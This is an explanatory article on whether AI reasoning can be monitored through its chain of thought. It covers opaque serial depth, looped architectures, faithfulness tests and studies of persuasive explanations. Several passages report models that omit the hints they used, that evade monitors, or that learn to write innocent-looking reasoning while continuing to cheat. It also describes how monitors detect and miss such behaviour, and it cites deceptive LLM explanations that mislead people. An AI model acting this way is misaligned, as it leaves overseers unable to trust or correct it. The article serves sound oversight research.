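Opaque serial depth measures how much hidden reasoning a model's design allows. It is the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that a model can carry out without passing through readable text. Calculations that run in parallel don't add to it, just as ten people who each add two numbers at the same time have done only one step in sequence. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the measure in 2026, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a more precise version.

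Redwood Research estimates the depth of a standard transformer as layers × (4 × log₂(width) + log₂(text length) + 17), with both logarithms rounded up. The width is the number of values that represent each piece of text inside the model. For a hypothetical model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and room for 131,072 pieces of text, the logarithms are 13 and 17. Each layer therefore contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, which gives the model a depth of 5,160.

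| What the invented model does | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Runs its layers once for each piece of text | 5,160 |
| Writes 1,000 pieces of text as a chain of thought | 5,160 |
| Runs its layers twice for each piece of text | 10,320 |
| Runs its layers four times for each piece of text | 20,640 |
| Passes numbers instead of text from one run to the next, 1,000 times | 5,160,000 |

The chain of thought doesn't add to the depth because a person can read whatever passes from one run to the next. With four loops, the invented model would have more depth than any openly available model that reasons in text, since Redwood Research puts the highest of those at no more than 17,000. But it would still have far less depth than a model that passed numbers from run to run, a design that researchers have tried on a small scale. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* also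 distinguishes between these two designs. A looped model starts afresh with each piece of text, apart from what any transformer carries over, and extra loops presumably stop helping at some point.

Opaque serial depth counts a chain of thought as readable even if training has turned it into gibberish. Redwood Research accepts this limitation so that a developer can calculate the depth before training begins. The measure also describes only what hidden reasoning a model could do, not what it actually does.

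Raschka thinks the concern about Astra is misplaced. Reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next piece of text, as adding ordinary layers would, but it doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. A model that reuses its layers more might need to write fewer intermediate steps, but so might a larger model that doesn't reuse them at all.

On the technical point, the critics mostly agree with him. Redwood Research notes that 60 layers run twice could replace 120 ordinary layers without much change in depth. Someone replying in the comments on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* sees no extra reason for concern when the depths are equal, but points out that loops make it much easier to add depth. A developer who wants more ordinary layers has to spend compute on them throughout training. With loops, the developer can train the model on a few passes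 and raise the number later.

This is why the argument is largely about precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a company lets its models reason in numbers that people can't read. He objects to the precedent Astra sets, since other companies have a reason to copy a technique that works and take it further. Redwood Research calculates that even doubling depth through loops would match years of growth under the older designs. Pachocki responds that OpenAI makes only limited use of the technique.

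Astra's limited use of recurrent depth is a good reason to doubt that it already does most of its reasoning out of sight, but it doesn't address the worry about future models. Redwood Research wants companies to publish the depth of their models so that outsiders can see whether this use stays limited. Without that figure, outsiders also can't determine why OpenAI finds Astra harder to monitor than its earlier models. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI says recurrent depth was not the cause. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks greater depth may have contributed significantly.

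### OpenAI's November study

On 10 November, OpenAI published a broader investigation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). The researchers looked at the effects of early training, model design, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models. They measured how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes in its chain of thought. These are indirect measures of how well an overseer can monitor the model.

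The first of these depends heavily on early training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers track progress in this stage with perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the predictions are. A perplexity of 4 means the predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8.

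According to the November study, models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning, and some design changes have the same effect. This is plausible by comparison with mental arithmetic, where someone who finds 17 × 24 difficult writes down 340 and 68 and adds them, while someone better at sums just writes 408. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and wants every leading laboratory to publish its own figures. If the link holds, written reasoning will become less necessary as models improve, even if no company uses loops again.

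A separate question is whether models can control their chain of thought. For example, a tester might ask a model to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. In March 2026, models were very bad at this. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking managed it in 0.3 per cent of long chains of thought. Another model wrote "Oops" after using a forbidden word, then used the word four more times. OpenAI said at the time that its models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor.

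The two studies differ on reinforcement learning. In the March study, it reduced this kind of control to less than a tenth of its earlier level. In November, Pachocki and his co-authors found that reinforcement learning and data written by other models can increase it. The difference may come from the models or from the kind of training, but developers can't count on reinforcement learning to keep control low.

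The November study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. It also calls its two measures "imperfect proxies", which is fair, since a person who can do a sum in her head may still write it down, and a model that can avoid a word when asked may never do so otherwise. Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that newer models are better at avoiding monitoring in some tests. In other tests, according to the business news site Inc. Russia, greater control over the chain of thought did not help models avoid monitoring.

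Developers still have some choice about how much their models write. In an earlier study, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, longer reasoning was easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, so a company could use the smaller model and pay for the extra computation, though the cost could be large with millions of requests a day.

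Training may also be able to undo some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output, making the output easier to predict from the reasoning. They tried it on three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, each in a different way, and all three became easier to monitor. The method needs no human labels. But a private code can carry as much information as plain English, so a developer who used this reward would still have to check that people could read the reasoning.

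## Does readable reasoning show how the answer was reached?

A chain of thought in plain English can mislead its reader, because a model can write a clear argument for an answer it reached some other way. Nobody can compare the text with the model's whole internal computation, so most researchers who study faithfulness introduce one influence on the answer and check whether the model mentions it.

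### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask the question again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and the model now answers A. Nothing else in the request changed, so the professor's opinion probably caused the switch. If the chain of thought argues for A on its merits and never mentions the professor, the researchers count it as unfaithful.

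*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test of this kind. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues rearranged the options in a prompt so that the right choice always had the same letter, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that if the planted pattern changes the answer but never appears in the written reasoning, something besides that reasoning must be affecting the answer.

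Those models came before reasoning models. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models by putting an answer in the prompt as a hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Barez and colleagues also cite a study by Chua and Evans, which found rates of 59 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which had not been trained to reason in this way. Training a model to reason may therefore make it more open about hints. But DeepSeek-R1's rate differed by 20 points between the two studies, so it is not a fixed property of the model.

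### What the hint test misses

Some of the apparent unfaithfulness may be due to chance. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) points out that a model can guess the right multiple-choice option, or solve a question on its second attempt that it got wrong on its first. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer to 60 questions, would have given it without the hint in 10 of them, and mentions the hint only in 20 of the other 50. It has then acknowledged the hint in 40 per cent of the cases where the hint changed its answer, but researchers who count all 60 will report 33 per cent.

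The test also counts every omission as a failure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that this assumes a model's internal computation can be turned neatly into a step-by-step account. A chain of thought may leave out the hint and still contain steps that the answer depended on. That is a fair objection to calling the whole text unfaithful, but a reader still needs to know about the professor's hint to understand why the model chose A.

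A good score can mislead too. As Barez and colleagues note, a model might mention every hint and still write other steps that play no part in its answer. The test also gives no information about cases in which the hint doesn't change the answer, which made up 67 to 76 per cent of the cases in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*. Earlier studies automatically counted these cases as faithful, but many models failed to mention the hint in them as well. If the hint really had no effect, leaving it out doesn't misrepresent how the model got its answer, but the omission would still matter to an overseer who wants to know that somebody tried to influence the model.

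Researchers are also running out of cases in which a model uses a hint. When METR repeated Anthropic's test with harder questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the hints more than 85 per cent of the time. The few cases that remain may not be typical of a model's behaviour.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes do without hints by tracing part of the internal computation, as Anthropic's researchers did when Claude added 36 and 59. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about the two paths they found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

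One path combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, and the memorised fact that their sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When Claude later described the schoolbook method, it was right about the last digit, which did come from 6 and 9. But it said the 9 in 95 came from adding 3, 5 and a carried 1, when that digit came from the rough estimate.

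The researchers also tested whether the memorised fact affected Claude's output. The part of the network for "6 plus 9" was active again when Claude completed the year 1995 in an academic citation, apparently by adding the journal's volume number to the year before its founding. When the researchers replaced that part with the one for "9 plus 9", the year changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 is 18, which ends in 8.

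Claude gave this explanation after its answer, so the addition example doesn't show that chains of thought are unfaithful, though people often cite it as proof. If Claude had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, it could have used those digits to produce the answer, and the same words might have been faithful. The example is a good reason not to rely on a model's account of what it has already done. It is also one of the successes of a method that gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

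Better evidence about chains of thought comes from problems in which Claude wrote its steps before the answer. When one problem required the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found signs inside the model that it had computed the square root of 64, consistent with its written steps. When another required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that left no trace in the network. Given a hint that the final answer to this problem was 4, it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. The same model can therefore report its reasoning faithfully on one problem and invent it on another, and readers may not be able to tell which from the style of the text.

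### Measuring whether a step mattered

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a method that examines every step of a chain of thought and needs no hint. They measure how much each step changes the probability that the model will end with the answer it actually gave. They call this change the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

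Here s is the question and the reasoning so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model reaches the final answer if it continues from s, averaged over the steps it might write next. Q(s, a) is that probability if it continues after writing step a. A step with a positive advantage made the answer more likely, and a step with an advantage of zero did not change its probability.

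The researchers estimate V(s) by cutting off the text just before the step, letting the model finish it 50 times, and counting how often it reaches the original answer. They estimate Q(s, a) the same way, but cut off the text just after the step.

The main example is a model's solution to a competition geometry problem, which contains two very similar self-checks. At step 220 the model wrote, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and added that it would check again. At step 305 it wrote that the coordinates of point A might be wrong. A reader would probably think the model had caught itself making a mistake both times.

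The check at step 220 had no effect on the probability of the final answer. The check at step 305 found a wrong sign in the position of the point and raised the probability from about 52 to about 94 per cent, or from roughly 26 to 47 successes in 50 continuations. The step's advantage is therefore 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

Smaller differences are harder to measure. If a step has no effect and the true probability is 50 per cent, two sets of 50 continuations will still differ by at least 10 percentage points about a third of the time. Du and colleagues therefore pool results from neighbouring steps when the probability stays level between them. They call a step consequential only if they are at least 95 per cent sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 points. When they split the continuations in half, 97 to 99 per cent of the steps that were consequential in one half were also consequential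 in the other.

Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2 per cent of all steps in the answers of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. Answers to harder problems had more of them, and answers to the hardest competition problems nearly always contained at least one.

The researchers also gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose stories whose writers most readers had blamed, then added a remark that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong. The model sided with the writer 95 per cent of the time with the remark and 37 per cent of the time without it. By the same measure as before, the share of responses containing a consequential step fell from 58 per cent without the remark to 15 per cent with it. In most cases the expert's opinion seems to have settled the answer before the model wrote anything. A chain of thought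 could therefore mention the expert openly and still consist of steps that changed nothing, which an ordinary hint test cannot detect.

### Could judges find the steps that mattered?

Developers often have one model read another's reasoning and pick out the important or mistaken steps. Du and colleagues tested this by asking four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 32 billion weights, to rate the advantage of each step from its text. Random choices would score about 0.02, and noise in the measurements would limit even a perfect judge to about 0.6. The best model scored 0.065 on the main set of problems.

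They then trained the same four models on examples of steps and their measured effects. The table gives the results when each trained model flagged only the 0.5 per cent of steps it rated most important. Random flagging would be right about 2 per cent of the time.

| Final answer | Problems | Flagged steps that were consequential | Estimated limit for a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | From the same sources as the training examples | 55–60% | 61–62% |
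| Incorrect | From a new source | 55–72% | 61–62% |
| Correct | From the same sources as the training examples | 8–16% | 72% |
| Correct | From a new source | 18–29% | 56% |

The ranges cover the stronger judges. Some judges exceeded the limits for incorrect answers because those limits are cautious estimates. The trained judges' most confident choices were about as good as the noise allows when the final answer was wrong, but when it was right, most of the steps they flagged had made no difference.

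The success with wrong answers may be less impressive than it looks, because the models often seemed to make up a wrong answer at the very end, and a judge could do well by flagging the step that states it. Du and colleagues consider the correct answers more interesting, because their consequential steps are those where the model works out how to solve the problem.

Apart from the forum stories, the study used only mathematics problems, and all the reasoning came from three small models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The models wrote most of it with their "thinking mode" switched off, which makes their chains of thought much shorter. For the one model tested with thinking mode on, the researchers left out responses of more than 600 steps because analysing them would have taken too many resources. The judges were also language models, so the study doesn't show how well a mathematician or a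 much larger model would do.

### A step can be necessary without changing the odds

A step in a chain of thought can have zero advantage and still be needed to reach the answer, because advantage compares the step with what the model would probably have written instead. These results therefore don't show that most of the text is unnecessary. For example, a pupil who always adds 36 and 59 correctly on paper has a 100 per cent chance of getting 95 both before and after she writes "carry the 1". The step has an advantage of zero, but if someone stopped her from writing it, she might get 85.

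Du and colleagues accept this and give a similar example from logic, but they sometimes draw a stronger conclusion. With thinking mode on, the right answer was likely from the first step to the last in 61 per cent of responses, up from 24 per cent with it off. They take this to mean that more problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". The measurement shows only that the model would probably get the right answer if it was allowed to write out its reasoning, not that it could have done so without writing.

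The distinction also helps explain why the judges did badly. To know that step 305 mattered and step 220 didn't, a judge has to know what the model would otherwise have written, which isn't in the text. A reader can often see what a step contributes to an argument, but finding out how much it changed this model's chances may require running the model again.

### When a model needs its chain of thought

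In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues defend the more hopeful view that, as Du and colleagues summarise it, reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well. This builds on the point that a standard transformer has to pass the results of long reasoning through its text. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down, but it has to write down intermediate results to work through a plan with 50 dependent steps.

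METR tested this idea by making the hints harder to use. It wrote 131 clues, ranging from simple notes that give the answer to clues closer to puzzles. In one, an email describes a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8. The reply says the target answer is the solution plus 4. To use this clue, the model has to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long, so the answer is 15.

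The questions were difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, so the models were unlikely to guess the answers. METR used only questions that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts. If the model then gave the right answer, it had almost certainly used the clue. METR also measured whether each model could solve the clue without a chain of thought. It classed a clue as needing a chain of thought if the model, without one, gave the clue's solution a probability of 1 per cent or less.

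METR then judged the reasoning by two standards. The strict standard requires the model to acknowledge that it used a clue. The relaxed standard also accepts a chain of thought that shows every major step of working out the clue, even if it misrepresents where the numbers came from. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamt it should multiply 8 by 2, then later adds 7 to get 23. This reasoning fails the strict standard but meets the relaxed one.

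Models often failed the strict standard, even with complex clues. But in 21,272 runs with clues that needed a chain of thought, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. The tested models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, all much larger than the models in the advantage study.

METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning without seeing the clue and decide whether the model had used one. It correctly flagged 99.3 per cent of the runs in which a model had used the clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those in which it hadn't. It still caught 99 per cent when the clue was so simple that the model didn't need to reason about it. A real solution to a hard mathematics problem contains a lot of working, so a correct answer without it looks suspicious.

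These results are strong evidence that the text can reveal complex reasoning, but METR had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues. It also kept only clues that the Claude models used at least 95 per cent of the time. A model that uses a clue because of such a prompt may be more open about it than one that cheats unprompted.

The strength of the argument also depends on how hard the task is. It works best for tasks that a model can do only by writing out its steps. If a task is easier than that, the model can do it without writing, as Claude did with 36 + 59. If a task is too hard even with a chain of thought, the text can't be the source of a correct answer, and the model may invent a calculation, as Claude did with the cosine.

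Even there, a model may need the text but not its ordinary meaning. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems when they could write meaningless filler such as dots, and others in which models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning. METR itself says there is no guarantee that people can understand the information a model has to write down. The models it tested did write understandable steps, but training may make their language harder to follow.

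### The case against treating it as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is an adequate explanation only if someone has checked it by other means. They accept that an explanation can leave out most of the model's internal computation, but they require it to identify every factor that had an important effect on the answer and to describe correctly how those factors worked together.

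They break this down into four requirements and illustrate some of them with a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. A model works out that the third side is 13 cm and adds the three sides to get a perimeter of 30 cm.

- The steps must be causally relevant. If the model would still answer 30 after someone changed "13" to "16", that step played no part.
- The answer must depend on the reasoning. If the prompt contains the false sum 5 + 12 + 13 = 32 and the model copies it without mentioning it, the earlier steps are not the real reason for the answer.
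- The reasoning must be complete, so it has to mention the false sum.
- The reasoning should be sound, meaning that it follows the rules of logic or of whatever field it belongs to.

The last requirement, soundness, fits badly with the rest. If a model makes a mistake, writes it down and gives a wrong answer because of it, its written reasoning is unsound but still faithful. The paper states that soundness is not strictly necessary for faithfulness, yet lists all four requirements as jointly necessary.

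Its explanation for unfaithfulness is that a transformer computes many things in parallel, while text presents steps one at a time. A model asked for the square root of 144 may recall the answer and calculate it at the same time. If researchers delete the line "144 = 12 × 12", the model can still reach 12 by another route. This is a good reason to expect written reasoning to leave things out. But it also means that an unchanged answer doesn't prove the model hadn't used the deleted step, because another route may have taken over only after the deletion. The argument from necessity depends on the model's need to pass results from one run to the next, and parallel computation within a single run doesn't remove that need.

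The paper's warning matters in practice because many researchers do treat chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers that used chain-of-thought reasoning, and found that 217 relied on the text to reflect the model's internal computation. Among 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did. An earlier version, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), counted 244 of 1,000, so the figure depends on how the papers are classified. Neither count measures how many of the papers reached false conclusions as a result.

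The paper gives two reasons for accepting people's explanations more readily than a model's, even though people also make up reasons for what they do. We can check a doctor's reasons against records and qualifications, and nobody normally trains people to separate what they say from what they think. Developers can accidentally train a model to do this. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues that the paper describes, models rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning learned to write it while they continued to cheat.

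The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Barez and colleagues want people to keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, and agree that the text may help produce the answer in complex tasks. METR also warns against taking the text at face value. They differ mainly on how much it matters that a chain of thought is incomplete, which depends on what it is used for.

### What the evidence supports

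People can check a chain of thought as an argument. Anyone who knows Pythagoras' theorem can confirm that the perimeter of the triangle is 30 cm, even if the model had memorised the answer. A doctor can likewise compare a model's stated reasons for a diagnosis with the patient's test results. This requires the reader to check the steps and not merely find them convincing.

Overseers can also search chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, especially in long tasks that a model can't do without writing. If a model cheats in 100 of 100,000 runs, a detector as accurate as METR's will catch about 99 of the 100 but also flag about 3,800 honest runs, so only about one alarm in 39 will be genuine. Overseers should therefore investigate an alarm before concluding that the model cheated. If the detector finds nothing, this is reassuring only about misbehaviour that requires written reasoning, and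 only if training hasn't taught the model to keep such reasoning out of the text.

The evidence is mixed on how well reading the reasoning shows where a solution went wrong. A trained judge can suggest a few steps to look at first, but a developer with access to the model can have it continue from before and after a suspicious step and compare the answers. This takes more work than reading the text, but it measures the step's effect directly.

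The evidence gives least support to using a chain of thought to explain a decision about a person. A bank's language model doesn't need to write out 50 steps to reject an applicant partly because of her postcode. The postcode can affect the answer as easily as the professor's opinion did, and the text may mention only her income and debts. In mathematics, a missing calculation can reveal that the model didn't reach its answer the way it wrote, but a paragraph about income and debts would look normal whether or not the postcode mattered. The bank would learn more by changing the postcode and checking whether the decision changes, repeating the test several times in case the answer varies by chance.

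## Are people swayed by how an AI explanation sounds?

A rejected borrower who reads a sensible paragraph about her income and debts may accept the decision, even if the real reason was her postcode. If any well-written paragraph would have satisfied her, she learned nothing from the explanation, and it may have stopped her from complaining. Psychologists were testing how much wording alone affects people's judgement long before chatbots existed. Their experiments are useful here because the experimenters knew that what they had added was worthless.

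### Irrelevant brain science

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes people more satisfied with a bad explanation. They used descriptions of 18 psychological findings, including the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. For example, someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80 per cent of people know this, when only 50 per cent do.

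Each finding came with a good or a bad explanation. The good explanation of the curse of knowledge was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, by saying that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves. Some participants also read that brain scans link the curse to circuits in the frontal lobe that are involved in self-knowledge. This adds nothing to either explanation, because it gives no reason why those circuits would produce the mistake.

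Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, summarise the results. The participants were 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts, and all three groups preferred the good explanations. Adding neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations, but not the experts'. Experts liked the good explanations less when they contained neuroscience.

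Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found a similar effect in experiments with 385 college students. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of both good and bad explanations, while pictures of brain scans had no further effect. In an online version by Väth and colleagues with 430 people, the neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise.

Their most striking result is that participants gave bad explanations an average of 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3, although these explained nothing. Good explanations averaged 0.89. Even some experienced neuroscientists gave a bad explanation 2 or 3 points. If many readers can barely tell an explanation from a restatement, an AI system doesn't need to add irrelevant science to satisfy them.

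Irrelevant science can also lower people's ratings of a good explanation. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge, this time on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation scored 0.83 without the irrelevant neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one scored about zero either way. The preference for the good explanation without neuroscience became clear only after about 400 students had taken part, and results varied widely between classes.

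In *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, Bennett and McLaughlin (2023) describe the typical effect of adding neuroscience to an explanation as small or moderate. The effect was stronger when people rated their own satisfaction or understanding than when they judged how convincing a text was or gave a verdict as mock jurors. So a person may like an explanation more because of its neuroscience and still make the same decision.

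People's existing beliefs also affect how they judge an explanation. In Scurich and Shniderman's *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (2014), participants read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. They thought the study was sound when its result agreed with what they already believed, and criticised the same study when it didn't. Scientific wording may therefore do more to reassure people who already agree than to change anyone's mind. For example, a scientific-sounding explanation of a loan rejection is probably less convincing to a borrower who thinks the bank has treated her unfairly than to a loan officer who already wanted to reject her.

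### A meaningless equation

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tried something similar with mathematics. He asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research reports to judge the quality of two studies, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, from their abstracts. He added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of the two abstracts. The sentence mentioned a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects" and included an equation that made no sense there.

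Participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher, but Eriksson did not find this effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. Good Authority's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013) lists medical graduates among those who were impressed, which contradicts the abstract of Eriksson's paper.

This was a single experiment with two abstracts, so it deserves less weight than the neuroscience results. In both cases, though, irrelevant technical material mainly impressed people who were badly placed to judge it. AI users are often in that position, since people tend to ask for help with things they don't know much about.

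### The feeling of understanding

People also misjudge how much they understand. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.

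Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things work and rated their understanding again. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain a mechanism than before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

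Researchers have found the illusion in experts and children as well as in adults without expertise. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) studied it in pupils from kindergarten to fourth grade.

One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works.

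Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reproduced the illusion in three preregistered experiments (they published their plans in advance) with 831 participants in total. After trying to explain how a zip works, people also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Two of the experiments included a comparison group that explained nothing, to check whether people simply give lower ratings the second time.

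This casts doubt on the usual account, that people discover a specific gap in their knowledge while writing an explanation. Failing to explain one thing may instead make them more modest about their knowledge in general. Either way, their first rating was a poor guide to what they could explain.

Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 could easily produce this illusion, because it describes a familiar method that Claude didn't use. A reader who learned to carry the 1 at school recognises every step, and may think she now understands how Claude adds. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises a related worry that people may feel they know something because they can easily ask an AI about it, or may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one.

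Some evidence suggests that people who use AI overrate their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews two experiments in which Fernandes and colleagues gave people logic problems like those in law school admission tests. In the first, with 246 participants, those who used a language model scored about 3 points above the normal level but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points on average. People overestimate themselves for many reasons, so this doesn't show that the wording of the model's answers caused the error.

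### Easy words and hard words

How easy a statement is to read can affect whether people believe it. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, in colours that were either easy or hard to read. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict and the easy ones true more often than that, even though the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true. Psychologists call the ease with which people take in information "fluency".

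Daniel Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found that needlessly long words made an author seem less intelligent, which suggests that technical wording doesn't always impress people. In one experiment, he replaced words in applicants' essays for graduate school with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus, and readers became less willing to admit the applicants. In another, people read one of two translations of the same passage by Descartes, and those who read the simpler translation rated its author as more intelligent. A hard-to-read font also lowered readers' opinion of an author.

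These results fit together if people prefer text that is easy to read. The remark about the frontal lobe was one readable sentence, and people could enjoy its scientific tone without effort. Replacing words with synonyms from a thesaurus makes every line harder to read. Eriksson's equation fits less well, because nobody could have understood it, but readers could skip it and take it as a sign that the author was good at mathematics.

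If people are swayed by how an explanation sounds, unreadable reasoning is less likely to mislead ordinary readers than reasoning that reads well. A user who sees a phrase like "disclaim illusions" knows that she hasn't understood it, but she gets no such warning from a smooth summary of the same reasoning. Companies that hide the raw chain of thought usually show users a summary.

### Empty, long and deceptive AI explanations

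In an early experiment, reported in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Malin Eiband and colleagues tested 30 people with a prototype app that recommended food. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and the third saw ones that looked like reasons but contained no information. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones, but with so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

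According to *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, earlier studies found that people prefer explanations that are longer, cite more causes, or add a name for the phenomenon, even when the name is uninformative. Language models can easily produce explanations with all of these features.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025) tested how the length of language models' explanations affected 301 participants. Koch reports that longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Koch suggests that readers treat length as a sign of expertise, as they might with a consultant who delivers a 90-page report.

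People can also become more confident in their own judgements when an AI system expresses more confidence in its own. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues that found this effect. It continued after the system was gone, so people may still be too sure of themselves without its advice.

Unlike these experiments, a preregistered study by Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025), *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations*, tested AI explanations meant to deceive. It collected 11,780 judgements of news headlines from 589 people. Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than a wrong "true" or "false" label alone did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations.

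An honest explanation is limited to the facts, whereas a deceptive one can include whatever invented evidence would be most convincing. But participants found explanations with invalid logic less credible and were misled less by them. So people responded to the argument itself, not only to the presence of one. Noticing invalid logic gives little protection against a valid argument based on an invented fact.

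### Reasoning traces and exam problems

Reasoning models produce long texts full of intermediate steps, so they might be especially good at persuading people who can't check the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow some of an argument but rarely enough to solve the problem themselves.

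Each participant saw eight problems, each with an answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the rest were chosen at random from a larger set. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement, on top of a $3 fee.

The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's full chain of thought, which the paper calls a reasoning trace, and a third saw another model's summary of it. A fourth saw a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct, and the last saw arguments for and against the answer.

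Palod and colleagues conclude in their abstract that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers, whether correct or not. Their results for reasoning traces don't fit this description.

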